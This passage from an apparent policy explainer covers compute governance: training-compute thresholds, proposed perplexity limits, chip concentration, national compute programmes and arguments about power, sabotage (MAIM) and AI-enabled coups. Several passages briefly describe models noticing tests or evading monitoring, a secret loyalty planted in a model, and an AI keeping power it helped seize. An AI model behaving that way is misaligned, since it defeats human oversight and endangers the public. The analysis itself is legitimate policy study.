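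A threshold on training compute also misses some of the ways models improve. Epoch AI finds that from April 2024 the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not for inference after release. o3's results on ARC showed how much a model's score can rise when it uses more computation per question.

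Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. A threshold based on total operations still applies, but the run is harder to find. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on chips on three continents. The run used a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 operations by the rough formula, which is less than a thousandth of 10^26. Training at frontier scale on widely scattered chips remains much harder. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because distant chips can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results.

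### The proposal to limit perplexity

If operations are a poor guide to what a model can do, regulators could measure the model instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

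perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's results since GPT-3.5 and predicted that new "transformative capabilities" would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. He also expected models at that level to be harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. Developers should therefore agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step.

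The measure, loss per token, depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so only the second appears to have crossed Pachocki's threshold. Laboratories could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same text.

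*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, raised more serious objections. Jared Kaplan, who wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper with McCandlish and others, welcomed OpenAI's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it is the weaker model by that measure.

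Kaplan added that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure without making the model less capable. Limits on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

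Even so, perplexity may be a better measure than the number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute because so much progress now comes from efficiency. But chips are easier to check. Inspectors can spot a data centre in satellite images and visit it to count the chips, whereas measuring perplexity or the ability to evade monitoring requires access to the model and the developer's cooperation.

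### Governing chips and keeping them concentrated

Regulating AI through chips is easiest when few companies make and own them. Five firms own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator can oversee most of it by dealing with them alone. A government that relies on such oversight for safety has a reason to resist new chipmakers, and new data centres in places it cannot supervise, even if they would make access fairer, and the five firms have a reason to encourage that resistance.

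Sastry and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem. They write that the small number of suppliers makes compute easier to govern and also makes it hard for anyone else to compete. They note that international coordination could become more difficult if many more states had large amounts of compute. They warn that sending chips only to states strong enough to prevent misuse would "disproportionately deny compute to less developed states". They would prefer to help those states build their regulators, and suggest subsidised computing time in the meantime.

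They also warn that central control over compute could let companies capture the regulator or help a government suppress dissent. In the worst case, an oppressive government could take over an international AI project and monopolise the technology. They propose safeguards, including exempting small-scale computing, reserving controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and allowing courts to review decisions. These would make abuse less likely but would not remove a regulator's interest in keeping the supply concentrated.

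How serious the conflict is depends on what governments disperse. A chip registry needs production to stay in a few factories, but it could work with many owners, because nearly every leading chip would be registered at TSMC. Governments could therefore give universities and poorer countries far more chips and still know where the chips were. Customer checks would be harder if there were thousands of cloud companies. A rival chip industry outside the system would do the most damage, and strict controls give countries that cannot buy chips a reason to build such an industry.

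Existing rules differ in whether they favour large or small companies. The November 2026 export rule favours established firms because it exempts American companies. The reporting thresholds fall mainly on the largest developers, and McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But a threshold meant to catch the same capabilities every year has to keep falling. If it halved every eight months, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 in about four and a half years, and a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rules would then cover many small companies, which could less easily afford the lawyers and safety tests. California's revenue test protects small companies from some of this, but it also applies lighter rules to a small company that trains a dangerous model.

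Limits on capability could help smaller rivals catch up, because the leaders would have to wait at each limit. But the leaders would probably choose the measure and the safeguards that everyone else had to meet, as established truckers used ICC licensing against newcomers. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as commitments that each laboratory would make on its own, which may reduce the legal risk but leaves any of them free to withdraw.

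## Countries without large computing power and their responses, 2024 to 2026

A government can regulate AI through chips only if some are in its jurisdiction, and most governments have hardly any. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) were the first to map the problem worldwide. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centres near one city. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. AI chips were available in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries.

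| Group | Best chips for rent | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | V100, a 2017 chip, adequate for inference | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Kenya, Bangladesh, Poland, Norway |

The census shows where customers can rent AI chips, but not how many chips each place has. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States 22, but most of the Chinese regions offered nothing better than the V100. The count also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland therefore falls in the desert, despite hosting LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, is in the Compute South.

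Ten experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues helped explain the pattern. Export controls account for China's older chips, but not Brazil's. Cloud companies put their best training chips in the United States because the first large customers were there, and developers elsewhere could send their training work to America at little cost. Inference benefits more than training from being close to users, so the older chips used for it are spread more widely. The gap should narrow if it only reflects slow delivery of new chips, but it could last if it comes from the savings of building one huge cluster instead of ten small ones.

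A 2025 update to the 2023 census added three European cloud companies. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The 2023 census had also found AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the companies had retired some old chips or the newer census counted differently. Ownership was more concentrated than location. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the same method to track countries' capacity, and likewise records the types of chip but not the quantities.

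### What dependence means in practice

Renting a chip costs roughly the same in most places. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), compared Google's and Amazon's prices in the countries it studied and found most of them within a 10% band. Incomes vary far more. At $2 an hour, one chip costs about $17,500 a year, which is a fifth of GDP per person in the United States and about eight times GDP per person in Kenya. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, lower-middle-income countries, home to around three billion people, bought 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries' share rounded to zero.

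Distance adds a delay, because a signal needs at least 0.12 seconds to travel by optical fibre from Nairobi to Virginia and back. The delay is hard to notice in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, but it's awkward in a spoken conversation and could be dangerous in an industrial robot. Customers may also have to wait for capacity, because some cloud regions have very few of the chips that providers advertise there.

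Data held in a country's own data centres can still be subject to foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can demand data that an American company holds in any country, and China's intelligence law may have a similar reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion, to examine how many such laws could apply to. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of the value was 56%. Domestic companies operated projects making up only 11% of the total value. No operator could be identified for another 36% of the value, so the American share could be much higher than 48%.

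Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

American legal reach = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 76% of capacity

Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips give a higher total of 82%. The United States has 72% of compute, and American companies operate 56% of the 18% that is outside both the United States and China. Both totals measure legal claims, which the host country may contest. They also treat money invested as a proxy for computing power, and the data end in 2024.

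The most serious risk is losing access altogether. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls a state's deliberate use of the power to cut off access "AI coercion". Governments can also lose access because of war, as customers in the Gulf did in March 2026 when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

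### National and regional programmes

Since 2024 dozens of governments have paid for chips, subsidised their use or tried to attract foreign chip owners. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that governments and companies would commit over $100 billion to "sovereign" AI compute in 2026. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on data centres that year.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Results |
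|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion, 2021–27, including supercomputers | About 24,000 from Nvidia in JUPITER, the largest machine | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | About €30 billion planned | About 100,000 planned per site | No construction by June 2026 |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years, 44% of it for compute | More than 38,000 by late 2025 | Subsidised chips trained Indian-language models |
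| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | About $30 billion | US approval in 2025 for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for the developer, G42 | First 200 megawatts planned for 2026 |
| Cassava Technologies, Africa | Up to $720 million | 3,000 planned first in South Africa, then 12,000 in four other countries | South African site announced in 2025 |
| Brazil's AI plan | 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), 2024–28 | A new supercomputer planned | Upgrade of an existing one |
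| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million at first, over £1 billion more promised by 2030 | 5,448 from Nvidia and 1,024 from Intel | Isambard-AI in Bristol fully open since July 2025 |

The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that give researchers and small companies free or cheap computing time. The EU's planned gigafactories are meant to train frontier models. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them. That same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for proposals. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven gigafactories, up from five.

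European companies have moved faster. The French developer Mistral invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026. Even so, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's share of world capacity will be about 5% in 2031, the same as at the end of 2026, although European capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts to almost 21.

India took a cheaper approach. Private companies own the chips in its pool, and the government pays part of the rent, so start-ups and universities can use them for an average of about 75 cents an hour. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received about 4,000 H100s for six months and in February 2026 presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The programme produced usable models quickly because nobody had to wait for a government data centre. It does little to reduce India's dependence on foreign hardware, since American companies still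 design the chips.

The Gulf states offer capital, energy and quick permits, and their sites are by far the biggest in the table. Much of the capacity is for export. OpenAI helped plan the Abu Dhabi project and will use part of it, so the UAE is a landlord as well as a customer. Europe 2031 also lists large announcements elsewhere, with 5 gigawatts in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil, though companies often announce far more than they build.

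African and Latin American projects are much smaller and depend more on foreign partners. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or missing customers for 16% of the Kenyan projects in their data and 21% of the Nigerian ones, compared with 12% worldwide. The rate was higher still in some wealthy countries, at 25% for France and the Netherlands. The Atlantic Council's *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (2026) cites a forecast that Latin America's data-centre market will double between 2023 and 2029, which is far slower than the growth of AI compute worldwide.

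### Public compute for researchers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines public compute loosely as government-funded schemes that give particular groups access to computing power. A government can buy chips, open a state supercomputer to more users or hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services.

Britain bought chips, but such plans are vulnerable to politics. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Less than a year later, the same government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The Isambard-AI supercomputer survived because its money was already committed. It has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which gives it about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is too little to train a frontier model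 but enough to test one, or to do research in medicine and climate science.

For public AI research, the United States relies mostly on computing time donated by government laboratories and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides this time to researchers, began as a pilot in January 2024 and had supported about 600 projects by late 2025. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build a permanent version, but Congress has not provided anything close to that. Donated time costs taxpayers little, but the donors decide how much to give, and academics who study the large AI companies may hesitate to depend on them.

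JUPITER, LUMI, the Indian pool and the British machines have about 80,000 chips in total. Most are no faster than an H100, so their combined computing power is less than 5% of OpenAI's. Public programmes on this scale can give many people a modest amount of computing power, but none of them could support a rival to the leading American developers.

### A shared facility or a UN fund

Countries that cannot afford a large cluster alone could share one. Supporters often propose a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have jointly funded since the 1950s. The LUMI supercomputer is a smaller, working example. Eleven European countries and the EU paid for it, and each country gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. A Finnish company used it to train open-weight models for the Nordic languages, which commercial developers had served poorly.

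LUMI's members already had common institutions and trusted Finland as host. The members of a worldwide facility would have to agree on whose courts could seize its data and who could use it for military research. Physicists can use a particle accelerator for decades, but an AI facility would need new chips every few years. Its members would have to agree on each purchase, and the chips would need American export licences.

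The United Nations has concentrated on funding. An advisory body proposed a global AI fund in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for it, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund of their own, from public and private sources. The UN's $3 billion would cover about two and a half months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for rented computing capacity. It would soon run out if spent on training frontier models, but it could make a real difference if spent on inference and small research clusters in countries that now have none.

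### The Carnegie model of where data centres pay

Governments that want private companies to build on their soil need to know what attracts them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips and placed it in ten countries. It adds up twelve years of revenue and costs, plus a resale value at the end, and discounts future money by 6% a year after inflation:

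value today = sum of (each year's cash flow ÷ 1.06^years from now) + discounted resale value

The owner earns $10 for each hour of a GB200's time at first and less as the chips age, sells 70% of the available hours, and replaces the chips every four years. In the United States the site is worth about $10 billion. The model then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
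|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60 million |

Governments should speed up permits and grid connections before they offer cheap power or tax breaks. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the cost of building a data centre and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference to the total.

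The UAE ranked first, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranked second. Finland and Canada followed, then India, with Germany last. The order largely follows the estimated time from approval to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States would drop to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and India would rise to second if its projects took a year less. The baseline excludes the war with Iran. A long conflict that delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs would push the UAE down to sixth.

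The model's estimate of the cost of delay follows mainly from the discount rate. If every payment and receipt moves back by one year, a 6% discount rate reduces the value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. That is about $570 million on a $10 billion site, almost the same as the model's estimate. At a 10% rate, a year's delay would cost about 9%. Delay also matters more than electricity prices partly because American power is cheap. British industrial prices are about three times as high, so doubling them would cost well over $1 billion by the same arithmetic, far more than a year's delay.

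Phillips-Robins and colleagues also have moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India is based mostly on two projects by one company. They assume that revenue is the same in every country, although 5% more revenue would add 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage. A country with many paying customers may therefore attract data centres despite slow permits. Poor countries with few large businesses would be at a disadvantage, and India is the only one in the model.

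### Pooling among democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that the United States cannot build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home and should not rely on the Gulf for the rest. The American grid is short of capacity, voters increasingly oppose data centres, and foreign customers want some computing done nearby. The Gulf monarchies have close ties to China and generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

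One proposal is a loose coalition of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate, Australia has sunshine, and Norway has a sovereign wealth fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The United States, its allies and India together would have nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Members would speed up reviews of one another's investments, agree on common safety tests, and perhaps get easier access to American chips under rules they had helped negotiate.

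The United States would clearly gain from the coalition, but the benefits for its partners are less certain. They would get data centres and tax revenue but no guaranteed share of the computing time, and American companies would probably own most of the buildings. The paper calls allied worries about American reliability understandable and answers that American technology remains indispensable, but that dependence is why allies are worried. The paper also offers little to countries without spare power or capital, such as Kenya and Bolivia, which could join only as customers.

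The paper also suggests that a country hosting even a few per cent of the world's compute could gain leverage by threatening to switch it off, as oil exporters have done by threatening to cut supply. That threat looks weak while compute is growing so quickly, because at recent rates the world adds 5% in about three weeks. The companies whose work ran in that country would still suffer.

### What a national data centre secures

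Most of these programmes promise "sovereignty", which can mean several things. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish three criteria: whether the data centre is in the country, whether a domestic company owns it, and whether its chips come from a domestic designer. Thirty-three countries met the first criterion in the 2025 census. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the second, though the census missed small local providers. Almost no country outside the United States and China can meet the third. Richardson and colleagues found American designs in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

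A country has some control over a foreign-owned data centre on its territory. Its government can tax the owner, send inspectors, require data to stay in the country and, in an emergency, take over the building. It can't do any of this with a server in Virginia. But an American operator also has to obey American law, and may be able to shut the system down remotely.

A country with its own data centre full of American chips avoids the risk of suddenly losing its computing power, though it still needs new chips. If a foreign government stops all further sales, the existing machines keep working, so hospitals and ministries lose nothing at first. But the country's share of the world's compute shrinks quickly as the total grows, and its chips begin to wear out within a few years. This gradual decline gives its government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

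Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" AI packages. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviews those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and finds that they increase local control over data and equipment, but often change the form of a country's dependence rather than end it. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act tries to distinguish strong sovereignty offerings from weak ones. It sets four levels, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. This is sensible because tax records need more protection than tourist information.

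Almost no country can become fully independent. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others, finds second suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch. With such an arrangement, Nayara's staff could have moved to another email provider. The approach helps less with the best chips, because no other supplier can replace TSMC.

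### Renting, downloading or owning

Some economists think poor countries should not try to own much compute. Grigorian, in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments with heavy debts have little money for AI industrial policy, often underestimate its cost, and would do better to create conditions for businesses to use existing AI. CSET similarly argues that for countries behind the frontier, rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty.

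Selling computing power to foreigners looks no easier. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%. Several developing countries could produce compute cheaply, but buyers worry about unstable regulation, weak data protection and power contracts that a government might break. Small premiums for these risks cancel the gain from cheap electricity.

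Whether a government saves money by buying chips depends on how busy it can keep them. An H100 bought at its original price of $34,000 and replaced after four years costs about $10,600 a year, including electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and a share of a building that lasts fifteen years, but not interest or staff. Renting one at $2 an hour costs the same for about 5,300 hours, or 60% of the year. A national laboratory with a long queue of users can reach that level of use, but a ministry that runs a chatbot in office hours cannot. At the scarcity price of nearly $8 an hour that Anthropic has paid, owning would be cheaper for anyone who used the chip more than 15% of the time. Renting is therefore least attractive when chips are scarce, which is also when small customers are most likely to be turned away.

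Open-weight models make renting safer. A government that has downloaded one can run it on any suitable hardware and adapt it for a small fraction of the cost of training a new one, and the developer cannot take it back. A Chilean research centre and partners across Latin America released Latam-GPT in February 2026. It builds on Meta's Llama and had a budget of about $550,000. But its makers depend on Meta, or on a Chinese company, to keep publishing better models.

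Most poor countries would probably do best to rent computing power for ordinary work, keep copies of good open-weight models, and own enough chips to run the most important public services if a foreign supplier withdraws. American farmers did something similar in the 1930s, when their cooperatives owned the local wires and bought power from government dams. They could count on the supply because they had helped elect the government that owned the dams.

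## How concentrated compute could change the balance of power

Governments with no chips of their own worry mainly about losing access to other countries' chips. The United States and China worry more about each other, because a lead in compute might bring a lead in wealth, weapons or influence. Strategists give four main reasons to expect this, each of which depends on premises that could be false.

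| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | A capable model can do skilled work. Every running copy needs chips. More skilled work brings more economic and military power. | The state with the most chips pulls ahead of the others. |
| Leverage | Many countries rely on chips and models from a few. The governments of those few can make companies cut customers off. | They can win concessions by threatening to do so. |
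| Striking first | A state expects a rival's AI lead to become permanent. It can still damage the rival's project. Waiting looks worse than retaliation. | It has a reason to attack or sabotage the project now. |
| Seizing power | A ruler needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could do much of their work. A few people could control the AI. | A small group could take over a state without that cooperation. |

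### Compute as labour

Historically, a state's power depended on its wealth and the size of its population. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that chips could matter more, because AI agents that work around the clock are "effectively turning capital into labor". They expect a country's strength to depend on how good its models are and how many copies it can run.

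Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a lenient, deal-making approach to China, the American total peaks at seven times China's in 2027. If both countries had equally good models and used the same share of their chips for research, the United States could run seven times as many AI researchers.

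It would probably not get seven times the results. Researchers duplicate one another's work, queue for the same equipment and use up the easy ideas first. If output grows with the square root of their number, then:

ratio of output = √(ratio of researchers) = √7 ≈ 2.6

The same rule, applied to all of Rhodium Group's scenarios, gives much smaller gaps in output than in compute:

| American policy | Year | Chinese chip production | Compute ratio | Output ratio |
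|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2027 | | 7 | 2.6 |
| Lenient | 2030 | Grows slowly | 5 | 2.2 |
| Lenient | 2030 | Grows quickly | 3 | 1.7 |
| Strict | 2027 | | 12 | 3.5 |
| Strict | 2030 | Grows slowly | 17 | 4.1 |
| Strict | 2030 | Grows quickly | 5 | 2.2 |

The square root is only an illustration, and the true relation must vary by task. Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide up, so seven times as many copies might find almost seven times as many flaws. Military planning may gain little from extra copies, since an army can follow only one plan at a time.

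A gap of 2.6 to 1 could still grow if AI systems do research that makes the next generation of AI systems better researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million human researchers. They point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. A tenfold speedup from that much added research already allows for steeply diminishing returns.

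According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think the first country whose models can build their own successors may gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, regards such models as another step in normal development. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Rhodium Group judges that fully autonomous AI research is not yet possible but may be close.

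### Access as leverage

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described what they called "weaponized interdependence". They observed that many global networks depend on a few central hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an opponent off. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, gives the example of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure. A century earlier, Britain had used telegraph cables both to monitor messages and to cut off opponents.

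Companies that rent out AI models handle their customers' questions and documents, and can stop the service at any time. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Although the purpose was security rather than coercion, customers outside the United States stood to lose a service through a decision their own governments had no part in.

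Leverage of this kind tends to weaken with use, because each threat gives the target a reason to find another supplier. China also has leverage over the United States. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, warns that electronics sold around the world contain Chinese circuit boards and that the United States may soon depend on China for the older types of chip used in many devices. When China threatened to restrict rare earths in October 2025, it quickly won a concession.

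Control of compute therefore gives the United States more power over countries such as Kenya or Poland, which cannot make a comparable threat, than over China. It changes the balance between the two strongest states less than the argument suggests.

### Striking first

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that fell far behind would act before its rival finished building a superhuman AI, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They predict that states will sabotage such projects, and that fear of sabotage will discourage anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

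They set out the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A state would have trouble protecting a large AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the commission that published *Chained to China* had recommended. A huge desert compound for such a project would be visible to satellites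 and would invite attack, even though the project was meant to make such attacks irrelevant.

A simple calculation shows when an attack would make sense:

chance the project succeeds × chance the attack stops it × loss if it succeeds > cost of attacking

Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival's AI project succeeded. A missile strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project but would provoke retaliation that does 30 units of harm. The strike is worthwhile only if the project is more than 60% likely to succeed. A secret hack has a 20% chance of stopping the project and would bring the government 2 units of harm. It is worthwhile if the project is more than 10% likely to succeed. Quiet sabotage is therefore much more likely than a missile strike, and a government might attempt it even against a project that poses little danger.

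The argument has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

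Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND pointed out in 2025 that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, a government threatens to prevent a development that has not happened yet, so it has to guess how close its rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies could easily miss a breakthrough, or wrongly believe one had happened and start a conflict. The events of 2026 strengthen this objection, because Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and from outside a data centre reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers.

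Sabotage may also achieve little. Developers keep copies of their models and can move work to another site, so an attack might delay them by only weeks or months. China has more reason to fear falling behind, but the United States could cripple Chinese development more easily than China could cripple American development, because China has much less compute and American companies spread theirs over many sites. Hackers and insiders reduce this imbalance, since they do not need to destroy every site.

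Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require certainty, since even a moderate risk of sabotage might make a company hesitate before spending $100 billion. But a government that expects sabotage only to delay its project may accept the risk and hurry, and nobody has agreed on what is forbidden. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They want the powers to explain in advance how they would respond, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.

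### Seizing power from within

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and they can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, whoever commanded the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

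Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* lists three risk factors for a coup. Institutions could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to the person at the top. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that appears to work normally, and every copy in the army or police would share it. A few people could have sole access to systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and established democracies are also at risk.

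Concentrated compute matters most to the risk of exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. No project is close to a monopoly, since even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A rival company or a government agency could probably use comparable AI to detect or resist a plot. Control within a project is harder for outsiders to assess. An executive who secretly diverted a tenth of OpenAI's chips to private use would have had about 170,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 30 times as many chips as Britain's largest public AI machine.

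Seizing power with AI would take much more than software, because people still drive the tanks, guard the prisons and maintain the power stations, and robots can't yet replace most of them. However, coup plotters have rarely needed to defeat everyone. They usually win by convincing other officials that resistance is hopeless, and AI might help them do that before it could replace an army.

A comment on the LessWrong version of the summary, *AI-enabled coups*, raises a different danger. Plotters would have to trust their AI to take power, and could not easily have other people check it as it did so. If the system had goals of its own, it might keep the power it had seized. This risk should deter plotters unless they are overconfident.

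### Ding's three industrial revolutions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case against these fears in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that economic power has gone to the states that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity, so it matters less who had them first. Ding is disputing an older theory, which holds that a state rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry (AI chips would be an example) and collecting the profits before others catch up.

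He tests the two theories on three periods:

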